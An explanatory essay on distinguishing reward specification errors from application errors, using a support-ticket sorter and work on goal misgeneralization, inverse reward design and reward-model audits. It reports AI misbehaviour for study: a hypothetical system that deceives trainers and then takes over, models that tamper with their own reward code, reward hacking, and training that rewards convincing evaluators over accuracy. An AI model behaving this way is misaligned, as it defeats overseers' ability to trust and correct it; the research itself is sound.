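# Can a reward specification be sound while its use at deployment is systematically skewed?

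## Rewards, policies and the two kinds of error

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by scoring what it does. The system tries something, a program called the reward function returns a number, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Engineers long used the method mainly for games and control problems. It is now also a standard way to turn a raw language model, which only continues a text, into an assistant such as ChatGPT.

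A system trained this way can behave badly for two reasons. Its reward function may have given high scores to the wrong behaviour. Or the reward function may have been sound, but the system learned a habit that scored as well as the intended behaviour in training and causes trouble only on new inputs. These problems need different remedies, but someone who sees only the bad behaviour often can't tell which one caused it.

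### A system that sorts support tickets

Suppose a software company receives several thousand customer messages a day and wants a machine to route each one to one of four queues: billing, technical, security or general. Managers write a two-page routing guide, and clerks use it to label each of 50,000 old messages with a queue. The reward function is one line of code that gives the system one point for picking the clerk's queue and zero otherwise. During training, the system repeatedly picks a queue, the code scores the choice, and the algorithm adjusts the system. At deployment, the engineers switch off the scoring and connect the system to the live inbox.

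The deployed system follows a policy, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, defines as a function from each state to a probability distribution over actions. Here the state is a ticket and the actions are the four queues, so for "I can't log in" the policy might give technical 70%, security 25% and general 5%. Lambert's first example is a thermostat that earns one point whenever the room is within 2° of 70°F. It might learn a policy of turning the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise. The policy chooses the current action, and the reward depends on the temperature that results. In a room that keeps warming long after the heater goes off, this policy would overshoot even though the reward function is unchanged.

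Some qualities are too hard to score with a line of code. If the company also wants the system to draft a polite reply, it can show clerks pairs of drafts, ask which is better, and train a second model to predict their choices. The second model is called a reward model, and the whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Either way, training searches for the policy π with the highest average reward. Lambert writes the version for language models with an extra term, which in simplified notation is:

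maximize over π: average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

x is a ticket from the training set, y is the system's answer and r is the reward. KL measures how far the policy has moved from π_ref, the model before this stage of training, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. The average covers only training tickets, so two policies that give the same answers on all of them get the same score, even if they would treat other tickets very differently. Engineers add the β term because the reward is at best a proxy for what people want, and optimizing a proxy too strongly produces behavior that people don't want. But the term also preserves habits of the starting model, including some that the reward would otherwise have trained away.

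### Where things go wrong between intention and behaviour

Four steps lie between what the company wants and what happens to a customer's message.

The managers want every message to reach people who can solve it, and they first have to turn that wish into rules a clerk can follow. Lawyers face the same difficulty. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article on technology law, borrows two terms from the legal philosopher Schauer. A rule is overinclusive if it catches cases its purpose does not cover, and underinclusive if it misses cases it should catch. A 55 mph speed limit is both, but it can still be a better rule than "drive safely" because people can follow it and police can enforce it. The 1967 treaty that banned nuclear weapons "in orbit" worked less well, because it did not cover missiles the Soviet Union planned that would enter an orbital path and come down before completing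 a circle. In the ticket example, a rule in the guide that sends any message about a charge to billing would be overinclusive, because it would send "Someone got into my account and bought three licences" to the wrong team.

The rules must then be turned into a numerical reward. The code in the example compares the system's choice with a clerk's label, so if clerks hurrying on Friday afternoons label everything "general", the code rewards the system for doing the same. The best-known failure at this step is a boat-racing game from 2016, in which researchers at OpenAI rewarded points instead of finishing the race, and the boat drove in circles collecting power-ups. DeepMind (2020) had collected around 60 cases of systems that exploited their scoring in similar ways. The problem remains when humans do the grading. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which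 feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that they were right, but did not make their answers more accurate.

Now suppose the guide and the labels are good, and break-ins go to security. But the company's old web form had a menu entry that read "I've been hacked", so every break-in ticket in the training set contains the word "hacked". A policy that looks for the word and a policy that recognizes break-ins get identical scores, and training may produce either. Researchers have seen a similar failure in a game-playing agent, which learned to go to the place where a coin always sat during training rather than to the coin itself. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) cites this case to argue that an AI system can learn the wrong goal even when its designers have specified the right one perfectly.

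The last step is from the policy to its behaviour in use. The company redesigns the form and drops the menu. Customers now write "somebody is in my account", and the policy sends those messages to general, where they wait two days. This is distribution shift, a difference between the situations in training and those at deployment. The way people use a sound system can also cause harm. A manager might send every ticket on which the policy's confidence is below 60% to general. Confidence is lowest for short messages from worried customers, so those customers wait longest.

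### Ideal, design and revealed specifications

In 2018, Ortega, Maini and colleagues at DeepMind named three points along this chain the ideal, design and revealed specifications. Their wider framework divides safety problems into specification, robustness and assurance, and ICLR's *Safe Machine Learning* page uses it to sort the research field. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) explains the three specifications with a robot that has to move a mug. The ideal specification is a hypothetical full description of what the designer wants, which is for the mug to reach its new place in reasonable time with nothing broken. The design specification is what the designer builds in, perhaps a formula that encourages distance from other objects and subtracts points for slowness or for putting the mug in the wrong spot. The revealed specification is the behaviour people observe once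 the robot is at work. For the ticket sorter, the design specification is the guide, labels and scoring code together, and the revealed specification is where live tickets go.

A specification error is a gap between the ideal and design specifications, where the reward scores some behaviour differently from what the designers intend. An application error is a gap between the design and revealed specifications when the reward is sound, meaning that it ranks behaviour in the cases in question as its designers intend. The system's behaviour, or the way people use the reward, still departs from it. A reward is sound only over a stated set of situations, and people disagree about which situations and whose intentions should count.

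Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, built this comparison into a set of tiny test worlds for software agents. Alongside the reward, each world has a performance function, hidden from the agent, which measures the behaviour the designers intended. If the two functions differ, a failure belongs under specification. If they match and the agent still fails, it belongs under robustness. The same comparison works on a single support ticket. For the message about the break-in and the three licences, the company wants security, and the possibilities look like this:

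| Queue the reward scores highest | Queue the policy picks | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| security | security | no error |
| billing | billing | specification error |
| security | general | application error |
| billing | general | specification error, and the policy does not follow the reward either |
| billing | security | specification error, though the ticket arrives safely |

The bottom row shows that a policy can ignore a bad reward and still get the right answer. Good behaviour on a case therefore doesn't prove that the reward is good there, nor does bad behaviour prove that it is bad. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* counts any divergence between revealed and ideal as misspecification, which includes both kinds of error. An incident report that uses "misspecified" in that sense doesn't establish which kind occurred.

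Systematic skew is separate from either kind of error because it concerns the pattern of the mistakes. Say the sorter misroutes 50 of 1,000 live tickets, or 5%. If the mistakes are random, any 100 tickets will include about 5 of them. But suppose 100 of the tickets report break-ins without the word "hacked", and 40 of the 50 mistakes are in that group, all sent to general. The error rate is then 40% for those customers and about 1% for everyone else, while overall accuracy is still 95%.

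A skewed pattern of decisions may mean that a system has applied a good reward unfairly, but the reward itself can also be the source. Rudner and Toner describe a résumé-screening tool at Amazon that gave lower ratings to applications with phrases like "women's chess club captain", and they put the fault in the proxy. Amazon wanted strong candidates, but the tool's training favoured résumés similar to those of people the company had already hired. The target was therefore skewed, and a model that fitted it faithfully would reproduce the skew.

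### Trained-in and consulted rewards

The meaning of "use at deployment" depends on whether the system had access to its reward only during training or still has access to the reward, or a written rule, while it runs.

No part of the ticket sorter computes a reward after launch, so it is imprecise to say that the sorter misapplies its reward. The sorter runs a policy that the reward helped to shape, and an application error here means that the policy's behavior doesn't match the reward on some class of tickets. Live tickets have no logged scores. To find out what the reward would have been, an engineer has to have clerks label the misrouted tickets under the guide and then run the scoring code.

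Lambert describes two techniques that show how small the technical difference can be between using a reward model in training and using it at deployment. In both, the model writes several answers to a prompt and a reward model scores them. Under rejection sampling, engineers collect the highest-scoring answers over many prompts and train the model further on them, so the reward affects the policy only through training. Under best-of-N sampling, the system returns the highest-scoring answer to the user and leaves the model unchanged. Lambert notes that chat products often use techniques like best-of-N in their "Pro" tiers, which spend extra computation on each query.

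The company could likewise keep the reward model running in the live system to score drafted replies. It could also paste the routing guide into the text that a language model reads with every ticket. The live system would then be consulting a specification, which it could misapply in the ordinary sense of the word. It can follow the wrong clause of the guide, or apply the guide more strictly to one group of customers than to another. The reward model can have to score a kind of reply that its training never covered. Engineers can see which reply scored highest, and they can change the guide without retraining anything. Many systems will combine habits learned in training with rules consulted at deployment, and a skew can come from either.

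### Different errors, different repairs

Fixing a specification error requires a new reward, while fixing an application error requires different training data, a different training method or a different way of using the system. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) separates the two problems because their technical solutions tend to look very different. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), likewise lists better oversight separately from robust training. Better oversight improves the judgement of what counts as good behaviour, and robust training includes working out which tasks need that oversight.

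Fixing the wrong part of a system can make it worse. The sorter sends break-in reports to general when they lack the word "hacked". An engineer who blames the reward might award two points instead of one for a correct security ticket. This leaves the original error in place, because every break-in ticket in training contains the word. It also changes where the sorter sends doubtful login problems. If security and technical are the only options and earn equal points, security is the best-scoring choice when the chance of a break-in, p, is above one half. With two points for security, it is the best choice when 2p is greater than 1 − p, which means when p is above one third. Tickets with a chance between one third and one half now go to the security team, though most come from people who forgot their passwords. The engineer has added a specification error to an application error. Training the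 sorter on a few hundred break-in tickets in customers' own words would have been a better repair.

The reverse mistake is to collect more data when the guide is wrong. Another 50,000 tickets labeled under the faulty rule about charges would train the system to send reports of break-ins to billing more reliably.

A system can have both errors at once, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* adds that they often amplify each other. The ticket sorter shows one way this could happen. Under the faulty rule, clerks label every break-in that involves a purchase as billing. The tickets still labeled security are then mostly those from the old menu, which contain the word "hacked", so the shortcut becomes easier to learn. If the managers correct the rule and the clerks relabel the tickets, the security examples will include messages without the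 word, and the shortcut will no longer score as well as recognizing break-ins.

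## Deciding what the reward is judged against

Suppose the software company's customers start forwarding fake invoices that fraudsters have made to look like the company's own. The ticket sorter sends them to billing, and the security team hears about the fraud a week later. An engineer who suspects the reward needs a standard to judge it against, but the routing guide doesn't mention fake invoices. Clerks who labelled one today might split between billing and security. The managers would say security if asked. The claim that the reward was sound is therefore neither true nor false until someone states which tickets it covers and whose judgement counts.

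Specialists who know exactly what a system did when it failed can still disagree about which kind of error it was.

### One story in two versions

What AI alignment researchers call "outer misalignment" is roughly a specification error, and what they call "inner misalignment" is roughly an application error. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses these names and describes a hypothetical system that writes pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared program that a human reviews and then merges or rejects. The system has learned to aim for clicks on the "merge" button. For a long time the best way to get clicks is to write useful code, but eventually the system steals money and bribes people to click.

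Rohin Shah, the first author, later turned a similar story into a quiz for a group of ten or more full-time alignment researchers. In the short version, programmers check every pull request during training and merge and reward only the useful ones, without ever making a mistake. After deployment, the system builds farms where it forces people to spend all day merging pull requests that add useless print statements. The long version adds that the system noticed during training that it was in training. It was already planning to take over the world and build the farms, and it wrote useful pull requests to trick people into trusting it.

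A majority called the short version outer misalignment, and almost everyone called the long version inner misalignment. Shah pointed out that these answers conflict, because the long version is the short version with more information. If the long version is clearly inner misalignment, the short version must be either inner misalignment or ambiguous.

A possible defense of the majority is that most of the ways the short version could come about involve a bad reward, so "outer" is a sensible bet until the extra details arrive. One researcher said they had reasoned roughly this way. Shah doubted that this explained the pattern, since he expected most people who had heard the short version to find the long one fairly likely. He also noticed that people changed their answers quickly when they talked it over. The quiz recorded the first reactions of a small group, so it is weak evidence about what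 researchers believe on reflection. But it suggests that experts can use "outer" and "inner" confidently without having decided what they are comparing the reward with.

### Three ways to classify a failure

Shah considered three ways to make the categories precise, and he wasn't satisfied with any of them.

The most familiar approach compares objectives, as in the table of ticket queues: what the designers wanted, what they built in, and what the system did. But what the programmers built in could be described as "how useful the pull request is, as a programmer judges it" or as "whether a programmer clicks merge". In training these always gave the same score. On the farms the scores differ, because a useless print statement gets nothing for usefulness and full marks for the click. The farms are an application error under the first description and a specification error under the second, and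 the training record fits both equally well. This ambiguity mostly disappears when the reward is a simple program. In the game where an agent learned to go to the coin's usual place, the code rewards reaching the coin wherever it is, and anyone can run it on a new level to see what it rewards there.

Another approach is to classify a failure using only the feedback that the system received during training. The failure is outer misalignment if that feedback was bad, and inner misalignment if the feedback was good but the system still behaved badly later. An advantage is that the classification suggests whether to repair the feedback process or the range of training situations. But someone still has to define good feedback. If it means rewarding good outputs and not bad ones, both versions of the story are inner misalignment, since the programmers approved only useful pull requests. If it means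 rewarding good outputs that the system chose for the right reasons, the long version becomes outer misalignment, because the programmers rewarded work that the system did in order to deceive them. The short version becomes ambiguous, because it doesn't include the system's reasons.

| Reference | Short version | Long version |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness, as a programmer judges it | application error | application error |
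| A click on "merge" | specification error | specification error |
| Feedback that rewards useful work | application error | application error |
| Feedback that rewards useful work done for the right reasons | ambiguous | specification error |

Looking only at training feedback also leaves some hypothetical questions. Suppose the system had left out a requested feature because it would open a security hole. To judge the feedback, an engineer would need to know whether the programmers would have rewarded that choice. Real feedback also contains mistakes, and there is no obvious number of them at which a failure becomes outer rather than inner.

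The remaining approach is to ask what caused the failure. Ngo, in *Outer vs inner misalignment*, separates failures caused mainly by incorrect training rewards from those caused mainly by inductive biases, which are a learning method's tendencies to favour some solutions over others that fit the data as well. He suggests asking how much the training rewards would have had to change to prevent the misbehaviour. The rewards were the main cause if correcting a few training examples would have made a big difference, and the biases were if even large changes would have been unlikely to prevent it. This seems closest to what an engineer wants to know, and it allows for degrees, which a later section tries to measure. However, both factors contribute to everything a policy does, and often there is no single root cause. Google DeepMind's safety plan, by Shah and colleagues, includes an example of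 a mixture. Researchers trained language models in settings that allowed minor cheating, such as telling users what they wanted to hear, and the models occasionally went on to tamper with their own code to change their reward. The opportunity for flattery was a flaw in the training set-up, but the step from flattery to tampering came from how the models generalised.

Ngo also admits that his test will classify failures differently as training methods change. Developers today mostly reward behaviour. If they learn to reward what goes on inside a network as well, failures that no reward can prevent today will count as faults in the reward, because a better one would have prevented them. He considers this a strength, because faults in the reward are easier to see and fix.

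### Rewards that nobody issued

Another difficulty with comparing objectives is that it classifies the failure by what the reward would have been on a farm. This seems odd, because the programmers never issued a reward there, and a reward that the system never received can't have shaped it. Ngo turns to causes for this reason, arguing that if no training happens in the new environment, behaviour there depends on the rewards in the old one and on how the policy generalises.

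An engineer can still find out what many of these missing rewards would have been by running the reward function on the new case, querying the reward model, or showing the case to the people who did the labelling. This answers the complaint that nobody knows the hypothetical reward, but a reward that was never given can't cause anything.

The hypothetical reward doesn't explain how the failure arose, but it helps an engineer predict what more training would do and choose a repair. If the clerks label "somebody is in my account" as security, adding a few hundred such tickets under the existing reward should correct the sorter. If they disagree about the fake invoices, adding those tickets won't reliably help until the managers extend the guide.

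Querying has its own limits. Ngo thinks it makes sense to apply the original reward in a new environment if the two environments are fairly similar or the reward is general, as human evaluation is. After a large change, there may be many reasonable ways to extend the reward, even for human evaluators. For example, a clerk can label almost any message a customer might write, but if the system forces a programmer to click "merge", the click no longer records the programmer's free judgement.

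### Counting the training data as part of the objective

Some researchers would say that most of this effort is misplaced. Wentworth, in *“Inner Alignment Failures” Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures*, argues that a failure to generalise from training to deployment is always an outer failure, provided that the training algorithm has optimised successfully. If a policy that behaves badly after deployment earned the highest possible average reward in training, the objective and its data are at fault for scoring a bad policy so highly. If it didn't, a better-scoring policy existed and the algorithm failed to find it. The same reasoning applies to a system that deliberately plays along during training, because the objective permits playing along if that earns the highest score.

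Wentworth's example is birth control. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success in an ancestral environment that had no contraceptive pills, so wanting birth control did not reduce our ancestors' reproductive success. Today it leads people to have fewer children. He blames the target, because success in the ancestral environment was a poor proxy for success in the modern one, however well evolution selected for it.

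On this view, the sorter's "hacked" shortcut is also a failure of the objective and its data. This changes only what the failure is called, so the repair would be the same as before.

Critics replied that training and deployment never match exactly, so every problem that first appears in deployment would count as an outer failure and the category would no longer distinguish anything. Wentworth answered that the environments needn't be identical as long as the training procedure can cope with the change, and mentioned methods that learn causal structure. In a later update, he traced much of the dispute to definitions, since he had counted the training situations as part of the objective and his critics had counted only the reward function. Using their definitions, he restated his argument as three conditions that together give alignment: a good objective, no generalisation error and full optimisation.

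More official documents also disagree about this boundary. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* says that goal misspecification often results from under-specification. Google DeepMind's plan instead treats under-specification as a source of goal misgeneralization, because several goals can fit the same training data but differ on new data. The "hacked" shortcut could therefore count as bad specification under the first document and bad generalization under the second. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* keeps the split between misspecification and misgeneralization.

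*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) takes the opposite approach and defines the alignment problem as a single gap between the true objective and the proxy used for learning. Its central proposal is to reduce alignment to generalisation, in the hope of a theory that yields useful guarantees. A single gap may well suit that purpose, but it is less helpful to someone deciding whether to spend this month's budget on rewriting the guide or on collecting tickets. That person benefits from considering the reward and the training cases separately.

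### A reward as evidence about particular environments

Much of the argument so far has assumed that a reward has a definite meaning in situations its designer never thought about. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) drops this assumption and treats a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, and only in the environments the designer wrote it for.

Their example is an engineer, Alice, and her robot, Rob. Alice expects Rob to meet grass and dirt on its way to a target, so she writes a reward that favours getting there quickly and staying off the grass. Rob then encounters lava, which the reward doesn't penalize, and may drive straight into it if it follows the reward literally. A reward that penalized lava would have produced the same behaviour on Alice's lava-free maps, so her choice between the two rewards doesn't show what she thinks of lava.

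The method puts this into a probability. If r* is the reward Alice has in mind and r̃ is the one she writes down, then in simplified form

P(r̃ given r* and the training environment) ∝ exp(β · V)

V is the average value, as scored by r*, of the behaviour that r̃ produces in the training environment. The number β, unrelated to the β in the earlier training formula, measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. The formula assumes Alice is more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour she would like on the maps she is considering. Rob then uses Bayes' rule to infer which rewards she may have meant from the one she wrote. Since no training map contains lava, changing the lava penalty in r* doesn't change V, so Rob remains exactly as uncertain about lava as it was at the start.

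Uncertainty about the lava's value won't by itself keep Rob out of it. Suppose reaching the target is worth 10 points and each step costs 1. The direct route takes four steps and crosses one square of lava, and the detour takes eight steps. The lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10. The direct route then scores −4, 6 or 16, an average of 6, while the detour always scores 2. A robot that maximizes the average takes the direct route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the route with the best worst case, which is the detour, because 2 is better than −4.

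"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on small grid maps. The training maps had only dirt, grass and targets, while 5% of the squares on the test maps were lava. Robots that took the reward literally entered lava more often than robots that used inverse reward design. In another version, two sensors agreed about the terrain throughout training but disagreed about lava, which one read as grass and the other as a target. A robot that took the reward literally could head for lava because one sensor reported a target there, whereas a robot using inverse reward design preferred squares where both sensors did. The method still helped when the designer had built no lava detector and the robot had only raw sensor readings. All the approaches did much worse when a classifier first sorted every square into a known terrain type, since it could easily mistake some lava for a target.

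However, the robot's caution makes it avoid anything unfamiliar, even a giant pot of gold. The method also assumes a simple pattern of designer error, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave systematic bias to future work. This seriously limits the method here, because the guide's faulty rule about charges would mislead clerks in the same direction every time, including on familiar tickets, where the method relies most on the reward.

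Later work kept the basic idea. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that the true reward needn't be in the set the designer was choosing from, so a designer may want something that the available format can't express. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has designers write a separate reward for each of several environments, then combines these rewards as separate pieces of evidence. A self-driving car reward designed for clear weather would be evidence about clear weather and might not carry over to new conditions.

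### InstructGPT and the shoplifting question

InstructGPT is a real case that has been hard to classify. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes training OpenAI's language model GPT-3 on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's outputs to train its reward model. When someone asked the finished system how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it gave a paragraph of practical advice, whereas the original GPT-3 had only produced more questions.

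Shah, Varma and colleagues offer InstructGPT's shoplifting advice as a possible example of goal misgeneralization. They speculate that the training included few harmful questions, so "provide an informative answer" worked as well in training as "provide an informative answer if the question is harmless". But Ouyang and colleagues had told their labellers to put helpfulness first during training. The labellers might therefore have preferred the shoplifting advice to a refusal, in which case the fault lay in the reward. One InstructGPT author guessed that the rewards on such questions were quite noisy, with some labellers preferring the harmful answer and others not. Shah, Varma and colleagues conclude that it is still unclear whether this was goal misgeneralization.

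Whether the advice was an application error or a specification error depends on whether labellers would have preferred a polite refusal, and a few labellers can decide which it is. The reward model is trained so that the difference between two scores represents the log odds that a labeller prefers one answer to the other. If 60% would have preferred the refusal, a well-fitted reward model would score it higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and the advice would be an application error. If only 40% would have, the advice would score higher by the same amount, and the failure would be a specification error. With an even split, the reward would favour neither answer. Labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, but that figure covers all kinds of requests, most of them harmless.

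The reward can also be judged against standards other than the labellers' choices. For the final evaluations, Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". By that standard, the training instructions were wrong for harmful questions, and labellers who followed them carefully would have passed the error on. By the training instructions, the advice may have been what the labellers were supposed to reward. Ouyang and colleagues also say that their method fits the model to the preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and researchers, rather than to human values in general. A user or a shop owner could judge the same reward differently.

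### Stating the scope of the claim

Anyone who claims that a reward is sound should say whether they mean for the training cases, the deployment cases, or any behaviour that strong optimisation might find.

The weakest claim is that the reward is sound on the training cases, meaning that it ranked behaviour as intended in the situations the system met while learning. A comment on Wentworth's post shows how weak this claim can be. Even a reward that gives +100 for driving into lava is sound on Alice's maps, because they contain no lava.

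A reward is sound on the deployment cases if it would also rank behaviour correctly on the inputs that the finished system receives. An engineer needs to show this for the particular cases that went wrong before calling an ordinary failure in use an application error. The ticket reward may be sound for break-ins that customers describe in their own words, but it can't yet be called sound for fake invoices because the managers haven't said where those should go.

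Soundness under strong optimization is harder to establish, because it covers whatever a system might do to raise its score, including things that no person or earlier model has tried. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) constructs an example where a reward that slightly confuses means with ends leads to very poor results once a system optimizes it. Something similar could happen if the company trained a chatbot to handle support conversations. It might give the chatbot 1 point for solving the customer's problem and 0.1 for each clarifying question, because good clerks ask questions. Clerks never ask more than three, so every solved conversation in their files scores higher than every unsolved one. But a chatbot that asks fifteen questions and solves nothing earns 1.5 points, more than a clerk who asks three and solves the problem. The reward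 is therefore sound for conversations like the clerks' but not for a system that searches hard for points. Ouyang and colleagues guarded against this sort of problem by penalizing their model for moving too far from its earlier version. The farms in Shah's story are another example, since the system itself creates the situation in which a click on "merge" no longer means anything.

If an incident report says only that the reward was sound, the safest reading is that it was sound on the training cases. The engineer still has to check the reward on the cases that failed before concluding that there was an application error.

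## Testing the reward itself

Testing a reward by training a system on it and watching what the system does can mislead in both directions, as Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) explain in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. A good reward can look bad if the training algorithm works poorly. A bad reward can also look good. Suppose a user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the reward ranks A first, C second and B last. While A is available, a system trained on this reward goes to A and nothing seems wrong. If A becomes unavailable after deployment, the system goes to C, the user's least favourite. To find out whether the reward is at fault, an engineer therefore has to check how it scores outcomes, including those the trained system never chose.

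### Matched comparisons

To extend the earlier check of having clerks label a misrouted ticket, the engineer can pair "somebody is in my account" with a version that says "I've been hacked" and give the two to different clerks who don't know what the ticket sorter did. If the clerks label both as security, the reward is right about this pair.

A reward model for drafted replies needs many more pairs, because nobody can tell from its code what it rewards. The engineer writes pairs of replies that differ in one feature, such as an added apology, and records which reply gets the higher score. People who haven't seen the scores then choose between the replies in each pair. The customer messages should come from the live inbox and include the type that went wrong. OpenAI compared scores in a similar way when it investigated ChatGPT's overuse of creature words, which a later section covers.

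*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) audited four reward models and three language models used as judges, testing five features of answers: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, the researchers took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to add the feature. Rewriting can change other things too, so they had the model rewrite the result again without the feature and compared the two rewritten versions. Three people judged each pair by majority vote.

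The skew rate is how often a model prefers the version with more of the feature, and the miscalibration rate is how often it disagrees with the human majority. A high skew rate isn't necessarily an error. The models preferred list formatting in 89.5% of pairs, but the reward models disagreed with people on only about 15% of those pairs, because people usually preferred the lists too. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time. Across all five features, 39.4% of model preferences went against the human majority. A model can also have the same skew rate as people and still disagree with them. If people and a reward model each choose the flattering reply in 50 of 100 pairs, their rates are equal even if they never choose it in the same pair.

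Bharadwaj and colleagues also looked at the data that all four reward models were trained on. When only one of two answers contained jargon, people had chosen that answer only 54.4% of the time. But on the test pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. Because a reward model is trained, it can exaggerate a faint pattern in its labels. For someone diagnosing the policy, this is still a specification error, because the policy learned from the wrong scores. The audit is fairly coarse, since with 100 pairs a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

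Human votes are a poor standard when people are susceptible to the feature being tested, as they may be to flattery. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) instead used questions with known answers. They kept only the questions that a reward model got right on its own, then added a user's suggestion of a wrong answer. The five reward models they tested then favoured the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. When a correct answer began with an admission of uncertainty, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

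Their results on length show why an engineer should repeat the audit after a repair. An older reward model favoured wordy answers. The developers of several newer models had chosen training data to remove that preference, but those models penalized wordiness so much that they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

These audits find only the features that someone thought to test. *RewardExplainer* (2026) automates part of the search. It generated possible explanations for one reward model's scores on 50 pairs of answers, filtered them with counterfactual tests, and grouped those that remained into six suspicious patterns.

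### Measuring the distance between two rewards

If engineers have a trusted reward, they can measure how far the reward they are testing differs from it overall. Subtracting one reward's scores from the other's doesn't work, because two rewards can have different numbers but favour the same behaviour. For example, one might give ten points wherever the other gives one.

Bonuses for progress can also change the rewards without changing the best behaviour. In potential shaping, a designer assigns a value Φ(s) to every situation s, then adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′. The discount γ makes later rewards count slightly less. Over a long run, these additions cancel out except for a term that depends on the starting situation, which the system can't affect.

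Gleave and colleagues designed a measure called EPIC that ignores both scale and shaping. It first puts each reward R into a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here s, a and s′ are the starting situation, the action and the resulting situation. A is an action and S and S′ are situations, all drawn at random. The extra terms adjust for what is typical of the situations at either end of the step, which removes any shaping. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standardized rewards over a sample of steps and defines the distance as √((1 − ρ)/2). Rewards that differ only in scale and shaping have distance 0, and perfectly opposed rewards have distance 1. A correlation of 0.9 gives a distance of about 0.22, and a correlation of 0 gives about 0.71.

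To compute EPIC, an engineer chooses which steps to sample and queries both rewards, without needing to train a policy or know how the environment responds to actions. Computing EPIC may therefore involve scoring steps that could never happen. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that a learned reward gives inaccurate values for such steps because they lie outside its training data.

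Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance limits regret, which is the value lost by using one policy instead of the best available one. Regret is at most the distance multiplied by 16K‖R‖/(1 − γ), where ‖R‖ is the size of the reward and K is larger when the sample gives little weight to steps that the best policies take. In an environment with 100 situations, 4 actions and γ = 0.95, sampling all steps equally guarantees only that K is at most 40,000, so the limit could be as high as 12.8 million times ‖R‖ times the distance. Regret still disappears as the distance approaches zero, but in a case like this a distance of 0.1 offers little reassurance.

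*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) introduced a family of measures with stronger guarantees. These measures also ignore how a reward divides points among the possible results of an action, provided the average stays the same. For a fair coin toss, awarding 10 points for heads and 0 for tails is then equivalent to awarding 5 for either result. To apply this rule, an engineer needs to know how the environment responds to actions or be able to sample its responses. In return, the distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. The distance also bounds worst-case regret from above and below, so a large distance means that optimizing the wrong reward could do a lot of harm.

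Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small, randomly generated environments. One version of STARC had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. Measurement was harder in Reacher, a continuous environment. The estimated distance between a reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90 when it should have been zero, on a scale where opposite rewards are 2 apart. The estimates still put the test rewards in the expected order.

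EPIC and STARC only compare one reward with another, so they can't show that either is right. Outside benchmarks there is rarely a true reward to compare against, and a company that had one would have trained its system on it. Gleave and colleagues suggest building a substitute from a large set of human judgements. If the substitute is within distance ε of the true reward, any other reward is at most ε further from the true reward than from the substitute. They also suggest comparing many reward models and giving more credence to large groups that agree. This is risky if the models share training data, as the four models in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* did. Those four may well have agreed with each other about jargon.

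### High accuracy and high regret

When developers have no reference reward, they usually test a reward model on labelled examples it hasn't seen. A reward model can do very well on this test and still produce a terrible policy.

Suppose the company's reward model scores 1,000 possible replies to an angry customer. It scores 990 correctly and nine good ones too low, and it gives its highest score to a reply promising a refund that the company will never pay. An auditor who checks all 1,000 finds an error rate of 1%, and one who checks 100 at random has a 90% chance of missing the refund reply. But a policy that maximizes the reward fails every time, because it always gives the refund reply. If the tenth error had been another good reply scored too low, the error rate would still have been 1%, but the policy could have been fine.

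Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, call this an error-regret mismatch. They show that if the test data include every possible situation and action with some probability, a low enough average error guarantees low regret. In the refund example, if the best reply deserves 10 points more than the refund reply, the reward model's errors on those two replies must add up to at least 10 points before it ranks them the wrong way round. Averaged over 1,000 replies, that is 0.01 points, so an average error below 0.01 rules out the mistake.

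The negative result is that for any level of error, however small, there are realistic data distributions under which a reward model can achieve that level and still lead to a bad policy. This can happen when the data rarely contain what the bad policy does. With a million possible replies instead of 1,000, the same 10-point mistake adds only 0.00001 to the average error, and a language model can write far more than a million different replies.

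Fluri and colleagues found that similar problems remain when training includes a penalty like the β term in the earlier training formula. The best policy under that formula multiplies each reply's original probability by exp(r/β), then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the starting model gives all 1,000 replies equal probability, and the refund reply scores 10 points more than the other 999, which all score the same. The trained system gives the refund reply 96% of the time if β is 1, 13% if β is 2 and 0.7% if β is 5. A strong penalty prevents most of the harm here, but it also limits how much the policy improves where the reward is right.

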